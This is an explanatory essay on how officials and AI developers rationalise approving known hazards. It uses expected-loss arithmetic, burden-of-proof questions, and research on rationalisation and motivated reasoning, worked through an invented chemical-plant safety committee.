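# How decision-makers rationalise permitting a known danger: softening, denial, common sense and harm presented as benefit

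## The decision to let a known hazard go ahead

Many useful things can kill people, so somebody has to decide whether to allow them. Launch managers clear spacecraft, regulators certify aircraft, governments license reactors, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models choose whether to release them. Often these decision-makers know about the danger beforehand but still want to approve, because refusing would lose them money, time or standing. That pressure can lead to rationalisation, a sincere search for ways to justify a conclusion they favour for reasons other than evidence. The same few justifications recur in very different industries, and simple arithmetic helps to show what each one does.

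A *hazard* is something that could cause serious harm, even if it never does. The United Nations definition, which PreventionWeb's *Hazard* reproduces, covers natural processes and human activities that may cause death, injury, property damage, economic disruption or environmental degradation.

*Risk* is harder to define. Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists five common technical uses, including the unwanted event itself, its cause and its probability. In many disciplines the standard meaning is now the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. That usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, an influential American report of 1975. A drum of solvent is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how likely it is to catch fire and what the fire would destroy.

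A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a technology or system that could cause large-scale harm if people misuse it, mishandle it or lose control of it. AI developers use the idea to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* separates "High" capabilities, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from "Critical" ones, which could create unprecedented pathways.

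### Who decides, who gains and who bears the harm

A *permission decision* is a choice by someone with authority to let a hazard proceed, delay it or refuse it. That authority may belong to a regulator, a court, a minister or the organisation that created the hazard. For frontier AI models, the most capable ones at any given time, it belongs largely to the developers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but the board and a separate trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

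The US government's role is less clear. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* describes an administration that avoids a formal system for vetting AI models before release but keeps informal ways to block a model or pull it from the market.

The people who decide seldom bear the whole loss. Investors, staff and customers share the gains from a release, while an explosion or an epidemic harms people who had no say in it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the dangers of eating saturated fat, which individuals mostly choose, with those of a liquefied natural gas facility, which tend to be imposed on a community. Company law can increase this imbalance. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, points out that limited liability caps a shareholder's loss at the amount invested.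 Insurance, bonds and compensation funds cover some of the remaining losses, but they all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards.

### The expected-loss comparison

One rule for permission decisions is the *expected-loss comparison*. A hazard may proceed only if

B > p × L

where B is the benefit of proceeding, p is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss if the harm occurs. B and L have to be in the same unit, whether that is money, lives or something else.

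American negligence law has a well-known rule similar to this one. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge owner shared the blame for a sinking in New York Harbor. The barge had broken from her moorings when her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B), and that an owner is liable if B < PL. In a permission decision, B is instead the benefit of going ahead. The two meanings are closely related, because refusing permission is itself the most drastic precaution available, and its burden is the benefit forgone.

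Suppose a company wants to start a new chemical process that would bring benefits worth $10 million. Its engineers put the probability of a serious accident at 2%, and the accident would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million. This is more than the benefits, so the right decision is to refuse.

With the other two numbers fixed, that answer changes to permission if p drops below 1%, L drops below 500 or B rises above 20. Each of these is a change of only a factor of two, and an honest expert could easily misjudge the accident probability of a new technology by more than that.

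The company's own sum may also give a different result. Suppose it would collect 8 of the 10 in benefits and could lose at most 100 before going bankrupt. Its expected loss is then 2, well below 8, so its managers have a financial reason to want permission even though the full sum supports refusal.

AI developers weigh these quantities, though usually without combining them into a single figure. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards, and does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Anthropic commits to explaining in regular risk reports whether and why benefits justify the risks it has identified.

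### Where each justification enters the sum

The table applies the recurring justifications to the chemical process. Before any justification is applied, the expected loss is 20 and the benefit is 10. The case and the changed figures are invented, and in every row the decision-maker allows the process to go ahead.

| Justification | Change to the sum | Expected loss | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softening the probability | p falls from 2% to 0.8% | 8 | 10 |
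| Softening the size of the loss | L falls from 1,000 to 400 | 8 | 10 |
| Denial | p becomes zero | 0 | 10 |
| Common sense | The hazard never enters the sum | No entry | 10 |
| Harm as benefit, through a larger B | B rises from 10 to 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Harm as benefit, through relabelling | 300 of the 1,000 in L counts as a gain | 14 | 16 |
| "Someone else will" | Only the probability that this company adds counts, here 0.5% | 5 | 10 |
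| Normalisation | A record of survival sets p, here at 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

Denial and appeals to common sense can both let a hazard go ahead, but denial is easier to challenge. Someone who denies the danger has made a claim about p, and a critic can ask for the evidence. An appeal to common sense dismisses the hazard before anyone estimates anything, so there is no figure to dispute. Leaving a hazard out in this way can seem neutral. Hansson recalls a 1950 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which recommended a strategy with aircrew death rates that the US Air Force considered unacceptable. RAND's analysts had left crew losses out of their calculations, which had the same effect as valuing a life at zero.

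Each unit of L relabelled as a benefit counts twice, because it reduces the expected loss and increases the expected gain. In the example, relabelling slightly more than a quarter of L is enough to reverse the verdict.

The argument that "someone else will" do it anyway leaves the total danger the same but raises the baseline against which the decision is judged. If the total risk is 2%, and rivals would create a 1.5% chance of the same accident whatever this company did, its own decision adds only half a percentage point. Normalisation, short for the normalisation of deviance, lowers p, the estimated probability of an accident, through experience. Each uneventful run makes a lower figure feel more natural, until people rely on the record of survival instead of the engineers' estimate.

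Any of these adjustments may be correct. New tests may show that p really is 0.8%. Some suspected hazards don't exist. In Hansson's example, a walker may not know whether the grass snake is poisonous, but it isn't, so there is no risk of poisoning. Long and well-documented use of a component is good evidence of how often it fails, and far better than an expert's guess about a new type. Nobody could run a factory without dismissing countless far-fetched dangers unexamined. The sum therefore shows which term a justification changes, without showing that the change is wrong. A critic who sees that the argument depends on p, for example, knows which evidence to ask for. The sum can't show whether the decision-maker lowered p because of that evidence or because of the verdict, since that depends on how the person reasoned.

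### Burden of proof when nobody knows p

In the worked case, p was 2%. Real decision-makers often have only a range, and then much depends on whether the *burden of proof*, the duty to make the case, falls on those who say the hazard is safe or those who say it is not.

Suppose the evidence on the chemical process is compatible with any p from 0.2% to 5%. The expected loss could be anywhere from 2 to 50, and the break-even point of 1% lies inside the range for p, so the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the company must show that p is below 1%, it fails, and permission is refused. If objectors must show that p is above 1%, they fail too, and the process starts.

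The default tends to be different in science and in safety decisions. Scientists place the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists, because they worry most about false positives. Hansson explains that this habit can be dangerous outside the laboratory. If engineers suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine but cannot confirm it, delaying a flight with a sound engine is a much smaller mistake than taking off with a faulty one. The precautionary principle in international treaties and European law rests on similar thinking. It allows authorities to act before the proof is conclusive if there are reasonable scientific grounds to suspect a danger.

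Some institutions put the burden of proof on the proposer. In a *safety case*, which the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965, the developer has to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) complains that safety cases for frontier AI tend to rest on developers' failure to find problems at the point of release. It notes that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that a test flight without a crash would not be enough to establish their safety. If this is right, part of the burden has moved back to the objectors, because a failure to find faults is being treated as proof of safety.

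OpenAI has at times treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. A draft US bill that Anthropic has promoted would instead put the burden of proof on the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt a release.

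The choice of default matters more as evidence becomes harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

A strict default can also sacrifice benefits that outweigh the risk. If the true p of the chemical process is 0.2%, refusal gives up a benefit of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes policymakers' version of the problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

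### What the sum leaves out

Even with good numbers, comparing expected values leaves out things that matter to most people, such as irreversibility. An average is a sensible guide for someone who will face similar bets many times and can absorb the losses, but a large enough catastrophe makes further bets impossible. Expected value also gives no extra weight to avoiding disasters. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so the second is preferable by that standard, and anyone who would rather avoid the mass accident is mistaken.

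The choice between permitting and delaying also depends on whether the decision can be reversed, which the formula ignores. A regulator can ground an aircraft after a bad month, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the risks then spread internationally and irreversibly, and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily.

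The sum also leaves out who gains, who loses and whether they consented, so a benefit of 30 to shareholders would outweigh an expected loss of 20 to neighbours who never agreed to the risk. A right to veto every risk would not solve this, because any resident could then stop anyone else from driving through town. Hansson's proposal starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, but makes an exception when the risk is part of a fair system of exchange that benefits the person bearing it. Drivers endanger one another and all of them get to drive, but it is much harder to say what the neighbours of the chemical plant get in return.

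Some hazards have probabilities that nobody can estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, and to harms that are hard to quantify. Precise-looking figures can also mislead. Three safety valves that each fail once in 1,000 times seem to give a joint failure rate of one in a billion, but Hansson points out that a single fire could destroy all three. Engineers have long used rules that do not depend on knowing the probability of failure. They replace a flammable material with one that cannot burn, build a bridge to carry two or three times the heaviest load they predict, and add barriers that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

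## What rationalisation is, and how it differs from reasoning, error and lying

Two managers can lower the same estimate of p by the same amount, one because of a new test result and the other because she wants the plant to open. The second manager is rationalising. The psychoanalyst Ernest Jones introduced the term "rationalisation" to psychology in 1908, in a paper for a congress in Salzburg. According to *Ernest Jones*, an entry in No Subject, an online encyclopedia of psychoanalysis, Freud accepted the term and it became part of the field's technical language. Jones thought people feel obliged, as rational creatures, to give a connected and logical account of themselves, and unconsciously revise their mental processes until they can.

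### A favoured conclusion and a biased search

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) have since made the idea more exact in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*. They describe a customer, Dana, whose newspaper seller accidentally gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once and keeps it. She tells herself that the man is a fool who shouldn't be selling newspapers if he can't count, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that almost everyone keeps extra change. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen somebody else do the same.

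Dana *favours the conclusion* that she may keep the money before she has any argument for it. On this account, rationalising an act always means rationalising a belief about it, such as that it is permissible or at least not foolish. Starting from the conclusion is not a fault in itself. Someone who is sure that it is wrong to kill an unwilling person for her organs may reasonably look for the argument that explains why.

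Dana's case also contains a *distorting factor*, something that makes a person favour a conclusion without being good evidence for it. For her it is the $20; for a safety official it might be reluctance to admit a mistake or to contradict what he said yesterday. A preference with good grounds is not a distorting factor. For example, if an ice-cream makers' lobby reports that ice cream adds three years to life, Schwitzgebel and Ellis think readers are justified in looking hard for flaws in the study and in accepting that a flaw exists on fairly light evidence.

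The distorting factor must then *bias the search*. Dana's wish for the money lowers her standards, so she accepts arguments she would reject from anyone else, and the wish appears in none of them. Finally, she must *sincerely accept the result*, at least weakly and for a while. If she knew her excuses were false and offered them anyway, she would be lying.

### Tests A and B

Nobody can observe a distorting factor directly, so Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two questions about what would have happened otherwise:

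- *Test A*: Would the person have kept the conclusion if the stated justification had not been available?
- *Test B*: Would the person have found the justification insufficient without the preference for the conclusion?

A yes to either question suggests rationalisation, and in Dana's case both answers are yes. She would have found another excuse without the wet newspapers, and she would have thought all her excuses weak if $20 had not been at stake.

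Schwitzgebel and Ellis call the tests diagnostic, not a definition of rationalisation, because a person can rationalise and still pass them. The answer to Test A can be no because even strongly motivated people sometimes give up a conclusion when they can't find a minimally plausible argument for it. The answer to Test B can be no when a habitual rationaliser comes across an argument so good that she would have accepted it anyway.

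The tests can also give false alarms. An engineer who cites one set of test results, but has two more that support her conclusion, would keep that conclusion without the first set, yet she has reasoned well. The ice-cream sceptic would fail Test B, since only his prior suspicion makes a small flaw seem decisive, but that suspicion is reasonable.

Rationalisation also comes in degrees. Someone who is slightly more confident than the evidence warrants is hardly rationalising, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis see no sharp line between that person and Dana. They warn, though, that slight biases on many questions can add up to a very different position. Suppose that the 2% accident probability of the chemical process is the product of five estimates, such as how often a pump overheats and how often the alarm then fails. If an analyst who hopes for approval lowered each estimate by 15%, no single estimate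 would look scandalous, but the estimated accident probability would fall to about 0.9%, below the break-even point of 1%.

A conclusion can also rest on an earlier rationalisation when nobody is rationalising now. Dana later sees a man keep extra change at a café and logically infers that, since she was allowed to keep hers, he is allowed to keep his. Similarly, a regulator may faithfully apply a bad precedent, and an inquiry into the regulator's motives would find nothing wrong.

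### D'Cruz's pretender

D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, doubts that the rationaliser is inquiring at all. He compares the rationaliser with two other people who mishandle evidence, both taken from an essay by the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga's friend Daria believes in astrology. When he showed her good studies against it, she admitted that they were strong evidence but went on believing because it made her happy. Elga himself accepted research showing that most people overrate themselves. He lowered his opinion of himself while he sat thinking about the research, but returned to his old opinion as soon as it was time to make dinner.

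In D'Cruz's own example, a prestigious journal rejects Fred's paper and gives detailed comments on its faults. Fred decides that his thesis is too original for the reviewers, that nobody could read all the literature they want him to cite, and that they may be planning to steal his ideas. Unlike Daria, he feels he has to answer the evidence, and unlike Elga, he doesn't waver when he looks at it closely. The evidence constrains him throughout, but only partly. His story has to be plausible but not necessarily true, so he can't blame the rejection on his choice of font.

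Fred needs a story because people can't argue themselves into a belief by citing its advantages. D'Cruz borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Foley, in which someone is offered a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat. The offer is a good economic reason to believe it, but it won't persuade anyone that it's true. Similarly, an executive can't use the fact that her bonus depends on a reactor being safe to conclude that it is safe. She needs considerations that seem to bear on safety. These can be points that only look relevant, relevant points given too much weight, or factual claims that are hard to check.

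D'Cruz's rationaliser acts as if he were guided by truth but aims at plausibility. He resembles the bullshitter described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, though he can have only himself as an audience. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who praises the Founding Fathers to seem patriotic and doesn't care what his audience believes about history.

The two accounts disagree about what the rationaliser knows. Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow that he may be reasoning as well as he can, with no idea that anything is biasing him. D'Cruz thinks that the rationaliser settled the conclusion before he began, that he may know his reasons don't establish it, and that he may end up with a comforting thought instead of a belief. D'Cruz uses these differences to separate rationalisation from self-deception as the philosopher Alfred Mele explains it. Mele's self-deceiver is trying to find the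 truth, but demands less evidence for one answer than for the other because one of the two possible mistakes would be worse for him.

Raising the stakes might show whether someone believes their own rationalisation or is only pretending to. In a later reply to Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), which defends rationalisation, D'Cruz describes a scientist who dismisses her colleagues' criticism on the grounds that they can't grasp her profound ideas, but who may start listening when her tenure decision approaches. Someone who fully believed the story would keep dismissing the criticism. D'Cruz accepts that many rationalisers come to believe what they have made up, so the dispute is partly about which kind is typical. For decisions to permit a danger, Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account is the better starting point because it can be applied without proving that an official secretly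 knew better, a claim that is hard to prove and in many cases would be false.

### Cushman's defence

Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, uses "rationalisation" more narrowly, to mean acting first and then inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. He is puzzled that people come to hold those beliefs. Gamblers, for example, think a horse is more likely to win after they have bet on it, which looks like a mistake because the bet doesn't change the horse's chances.

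Cushman argues that much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms. These don't work by reasoning, but evolution, experience and culture have shaped them to be useful, so a person who invents reasons for such behaviour can recover some of the information in it. An infant who pulls back from a ledge by instinct may then conclude that heights are dangerous. This belief doesn't explain the act, because it didn't cause it, but it is true and the child can use it in future. A pregnant woman in Fiji who avoids certain fish because of a taboo may work out that they are toxic, and keep them away from sick people too. If Cushman is right, a plant operator who backs away from a humming valve without knowing why should take his nervousness seriously.

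The journal printed 26 replies, and several dispute the evidence. In one experiment that Cushman relies on, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, such as Greece over Thailand, and the participants then rated the "chosen" destination more highly. Tom Stafford calculates that the shift was about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer add that most of the Fijian mothers told interviewers that the taboo foods were risky, so they weren't just following a norm. Cushman replies to Stafford that the experimenters assigned the "choices" at random, so the participants had little to learn from them. That is a fair reply, but it also means the experiment can't show that rationalising is useful.

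Other critics think rationalisation serves a different purpose. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that it protects people's reputations, and cite evidence that people rationalise less when they act in private. Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that it protects people's self-image. In a study he describes, people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews, although eating beef provides no evidence about whether cows have emotions.

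Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg's objection matters most for hazards. People who drive to work get constant feedback, so their habits come to contain real information. People save for retirement only once and learn the result too late to develop such habits. Approving a new kind of chemical plant is similar. A committee may do it once, and the accident may come decades later or never, so its members' instincts have had little chance to become reliable.

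### Rationalising before the act

Several replies point out that people also rationalise before they act. Ellis and Schwitzgebel return to Dana, who makes her excuses before she walks away with the money. She might have given it back if she had found no halfway adequate excuse. Eric Sievers imagines a prehistoric woman who is tempted to hide some of her group's food. She underestimates her chance of being caught, overestimates how many others hide food, and then takes some. Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak cite research in which people's view of the evidence shifts towards one option before they decide.

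In his response, Cushman concedes that rationalisation before the act "surely occurs", and he distinguishes two kinds of rationalisation by their function. The *self-benefitting* kind draws useful information from habits, norms and instincts, and generally improves later reasoning. The *self-serving* kind makes a person's behaviour look better, and generally makes later reasoning worse. He leaves open whether the same mental mechanism produces both.

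In permission decisions, rationalisation comes before the act. The reasons for allowing a plant to operate, for example, go into the file before it starts, and often nobody may start it without them, so a bad justification can help to cause an accident. The need for reasons also gives critics some leverage, because a decision-maker who can't find a respectable one may have to refuse.

### Four votes to permit

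Suppose a safety committee of four has to rule on the chemical process, which would bring benefits of $10 million but could cause a loss of $1 billion. The engineers report a 0.2% chance of a serious accident in each of the plant's ten years, or about 2% in total. All four members vote to permit the process.

Moreau owns shares in the company. She believes the engineers, but she tells the committee about a new test that never happened and says it brought the total down to 0.5%.

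Novak has nothing to gain. He mistakes the annual 0.2% for the ten-year total, works out an expected loss of $2 million and concludes that the benefits are larger.

Okafor has spent three years on the project and badly wants it to open. She argues that a pilot plant ran for a year without an accident, so the engineers must be overestimating the danger. But by the engineers' figures, such a plant has a 99.8% chance of running for a year without an accident, so one such year is almost no evidence against them. When a colleague explains this, Okafor says that engineers always exaggerate.

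Petrov has worked on the project for just as long and wants the same result. While looking for a reason, he finds that the engineers assumed an old type of relief valve. The plant has a newer one with a long and well-documented record, and the corrected total is 0.5%. The expected loss is now $5 million, so approval is right.

| Member | Believes approval is justified | Test A | Test B | Argument |
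|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreau | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fabricated |
| Novak | Yes | No | No | Mistaken |
| Okafor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bad |
| Petrov | Yes | Yes | No | Good |

The tests don't apply to Moreau, because they concern a person's confidence in a conclusion and she has none. Novak would have voted to refuse if he had read the figure correctly, and he has no preference to take away. A colleague could change his vote by pointing to the word "annual", but nobody could change Okafor's that way, since she has already replaced one argument with another.

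Petrov's case is hard to classify because he would have voted to permit even without the valve, yet his argument would convince a neutral engineer. He isn't self-deceived in Mele's sense, because self-deception ends in a false belief and his is true. He may even stop being a rationaliser if he studies the valve's record properly and would then change his vote on learning that the record was wrong. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this *basis shifting*, in which someone starts with a bias but finds satisfactory grounds that come to support their view.

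### Why a motive does not refute an argument

If Petrov is right about the valve, all four members voted correctly, and Moreau's made-up figure happens to be accurate. A critic who proved that Petrov wanted approval all along would know no more about the valve than before. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention the famous story of a chemist who discovered the structure of benzene in a dream. Where the idea came from didn't matter as long as he could defend it when awake.

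Motives still help a committee decide what to check. Someone who wants a particular answer tends to stop looking once he has it, so Petrov's colleagues should look for what he did not want to find, such as signs that the newer valve tends to corrode. They should also consider how much they are taking on trust. Petrov's interest hardly matters if he hands over the failure records, since anyone can examine them. But if he cites only his thirty years' experience as grounds for thinking the valve is sound, his judgement is the evidence, and a motive that could distort it makes that evidence weaker.

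In open debate, other members won't necessarily catch what one member misses. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that a community full of rationalisers would reject only the bad arguments, because an argument's quality can be hard to judge and the members may all want the same conclusion. Three of the four people on this committee wanted approval before they had heard the case.

Refuting Okafor doesn't show that the plant is dangerous, either. Her argument about the pilot plant is worthless, but the probability of an accident still depends on the pumps, the alarms and the valve.

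## How wanting a conclusion changes the weighing of evidence

Okafor, the committee member who had spent three years on the chemical plant, thought she was weighing evidence, but she gave one year without incident at a pilot plant more weight than the engineers' whole analysis. This is *motivated reasoning*, in which the conclusion a person wants influences the methods and standards they use to judge evidence. Rationalisation is motivated reasoning towards a conclusion that lacks good evidence.

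Most later research starts from the account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) by Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton. In her theory, wishes affect beliefs indirectly. A wish influences which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind, and the person then reasons from these in a fairly ordinary way.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

People with an *accuracy goal* want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a *directional goal* want a particular answer. A safety official can easily have both, since she may hope to approve a project and also dread approving one that ends in disaster.

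Wanting to be accurate often makes people more careful. In a simulated murder trial that Kunda describes, participants who expected to justify their judgements to others were less swayed by what they heard first. In this line of research, people who learned only after seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements did not judge any better, apparently because they had already taken the evidence in carelessly.

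Extra care doesn't help someone who trusts a bad method. In another study, participants who expected to justify their predictions about a person were more likely than others to make them less extreme after hearing irrelevant details. Kunda also suspected that wanting to be accurate could worsen the bias of someone who wants a particular conclusion, because a person who faces serious consequences for being wrong may work harder to defend what she hopes is true, but in 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

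### A biased search for good reasons

On Kunda's account, a person who wants to believe something can't simply adopt the belief, because she also wants to see herself as objective. She searches her memory for facts to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and she may combine them into new theories about why the conclusion should be true. She doesn't realise that she has recalled only part of what she knows, or that she would have recalled different facts if she had wanted a different conclusion. If the case looks good enough, she accepts the conclusion and feels that the evidence led her to it.

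Kunda and two colleagues tested the memory step by leading some participants to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group recalled introverted episodes from their own lives faster and listed more of them.

Wishes may also affect which rules people apply. In a well-known puzzle, a witness to a hit-and-run accident says that the cab was green. Suppose the witness is right 80% of the time, but only 15% of the city's cabs are green. The probability that the cab was green is then about 41%, because the witness will mistake some of the many other cabs for green ones. People typically ignore the share of green cabs, but participants asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer took it into account. They may have been looking for a rule that helped their client, but Kunda points out that they may simply have thought harder. The experiment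 couldn't show whether they would have used the rule if it had hurt their client.

The need for a plausible case also limits what people can believe. In one experiment, researchers got participants to describe a boring task as very enjoyable and exciting. These participants later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, against a comparison rating of −0.45. Their rating was higher, but still far below what they had told others. In another study, men who knew only a woman's tastes in things like food and colours did not like her more when they expected to date her. Other experiments had found that people usually do like someone more when they expect a date, and Kunda thinks these men knew too little about the woman to justify liking her more.

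A complicated hazard gives decision-makers much more material to choose from. The file on a chemical plant contains hundreds of tests, assumptions and expert opinions, so an official who wants to approve the plant can probably find something respectable to cite. Approval would be harder to defend if the plant had recently exploded.

### How long people keep looking

Decision Science News recounts an experiment from *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested people's standards for accepting unwelcome news. Participants put saliva on a test strip that would supposedly reveal an enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip never changed colour. People for whom an unchanged strip meant a deficiency waited longer before they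 accepted the result.

The same article describes participants who judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. Those who liked the student kept turning cards, hoping to find something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. In both experiments, participants only had to decide when they had seen enough evidence, without having to misread any of it. A safety committee makes the same decision whenever it orders another test or declares the testing complete.

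In Kunda's experiment, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine beforehand. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious.

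### The same pattern without a wish

Many findings of this kind can be explained by what people expect rather than what they want. Most students are healthy, so a student who gets a bad result from an unfamiliar test has good grounds for checking it. People who expect one answer should be more suspicious of evidence for another, even if they don't care which is true.

Suppose half of all safety studies are sound and always reach the right conclusion, while the other half are no more reliable than a coin toss. A new study finds that a chemical plant is dangerous. An inspector who already thought this 90% likely should now put the chance that the study is sound at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 64%. An engineer who thought it only 10% likely should put that chance at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or 17%. The engineer has made no mistake and may have nothing to gain, though an onlooker might accuse him of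 dismissing bad news. He should still raise his estimate that the plant is dangerous from 10% to 25%.

This objection applies to a famous 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each side criticised the methods of the study it disagreed with, and the two sides ended up further apart. Kunda accepts that prior beliefs could explain why each side found the opposing study less plausible. Edwards and Smith (1996) described it as widely accepted that people's prior beliefs affect how closely they examine an argument.

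Researchers can separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs by randomly giving people a reason to want a conclusion. In one of Kunda's studies, participants watched a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. The experimenters randomly assigned some to expect him as a partner in a trivia game and others to expect him as an opponent. The future partners rated his ability more highly. The future opponents couldn't deny that he was good, but they thought that the average student would also do well and that luck played a larger part. Participants could learn nothing about his knowledge of history from his role in the game, so the difference is hard to explain unless what they wanted to be true affected their judgment.

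Researchers can also measure beliefs and wishes separately. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which people said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study, and some did so without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to bias in these judgements. This doesn't separate the two completely, because people may believe a policy works because they support it, or vice versa.

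In practice, wishes and prior knowledge are even harder to separate. Okafor's three years on the project gave her a strong wish to see it open and also taught her a lot about the plant. If she judges a critical report more harshly than an outsider would, her colleagues can't tell from that alone whether her wish or her knowledge is the reason.

### What researchers still don't know

Hutmacher and colleagues think the basic effect is robust because researchers have reproduced it many times with different topics and methods. They are much less sure how it works. Kunda gave biased memory a central place, but a meta-analysis found only a small overall tendency to remember congenial information better, and the results varied a lot between studies. People may have good reason to remember an awkward fact if they expect to argue against it. There is clearer support for bias in how people evaluate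 evidence that is already in front of them.

It's also uncertain whether people judge unwelcome evidence by different rules or just examine it more. They may switch to another statistical rule, as the "lawyers" in the cab puzzle seemed to, or they may apply their usual rules only when they dislike the result. Both could happen at once. Studies also disagree on whether scientific reasoning skills protect against motivated reasoning. Some find less of it among people with better skills, while others find that these people use their skills to defend what they already think.

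The review identifies a person's self-image as the most likely trigger. The more central a belief is to someone's identity, the more strongly they should resist a challenge to it. If so, an official who thinks of herself as the engineer who made a project work will still be biased after giving up her financial stake in it. But the review leaves open whether identity is always involved, because similar biases occur in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with the self.

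### Akerlof and Dickens on dangerous jobs

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens offered a reason why people might keep a false belief about danger even when it could kill them. According to a commentary from FEE, an American free-market organisation, they argued that workers accept hazardous jobs because the pay is higher. Afterwards the workers come to believe that the jobs are safe, and they don't buy safety equipment when it is available.

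The mechanism is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. According to Kunda, psychologists by 1990 thought dissonance arose mainly when people freely chose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because the choice threatened their view of themselves as decent and sensible. Taking a dangerous job fits that description well. In dissonance experiments, people who had taken a tranquilliser did not change their attitudes, which is evidence that more than unemotional reasoning is involved.

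In *Crime and Punishment Again*, Dickens (1986) follows the 1982 paper in assuming that people can choose their beliefs, that doubt is unpleasant, and that people foresee how a belief will affect their later behaviour. Dickens also assumes that they can't drop the belief when it becomes inconvenient.

Suppose, for example, that a worker takes a job with a 2% chance each year of an injury that would cost him $500,000. His expected loss is $10,000 a year, which the extra pay more than covers. Worrying about the danger during the first year is as bad for him as losing $6,000. He could end the worry by persuading himself that the chance of injury is only 0.5%, but he would still believe this in the second year.

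In that second year, there is a 50% chance that someone will offer him protective gear for $3,000 that would prevent the injury. The gear is worth $10,000 to him, but if he believes the lower figure, he will value it at only $2,500, turn it down and end up $7,000 worse off. The false belief costs him $3,500 on average and saves him $6,000 in worry, so even a worker who foresaw all of this would choose it. If the gear were certain to arrive, the false belief would cost him the full $7,000, which is more than it saves, and he would be better off without it.

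A law that made the gear compulsory would let him keep his peace of mind without the $3,500 loss, although he would think the law wasted his money. Akerlof and Dickens used this kind of reasoning to argue for safety legislation. Something similar could happen to a regulator who has approved a plant and later must decide whether to require a second alarm. If she has made herself comfortable with the approval by believing the plant is very safe, the alarm will look like a poor use of money.

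Few people would recognise themselves in a worker who calculates which false belief to adopt. Dickens admits that it is odd to assume perfect foresight in an unconscious reaction, but replies that unconscious choices can still take account of their consequences. He also considers people who always react to doubt by changing their beliefs, whatever the later consequences. His results can apply more widely under this assumption.

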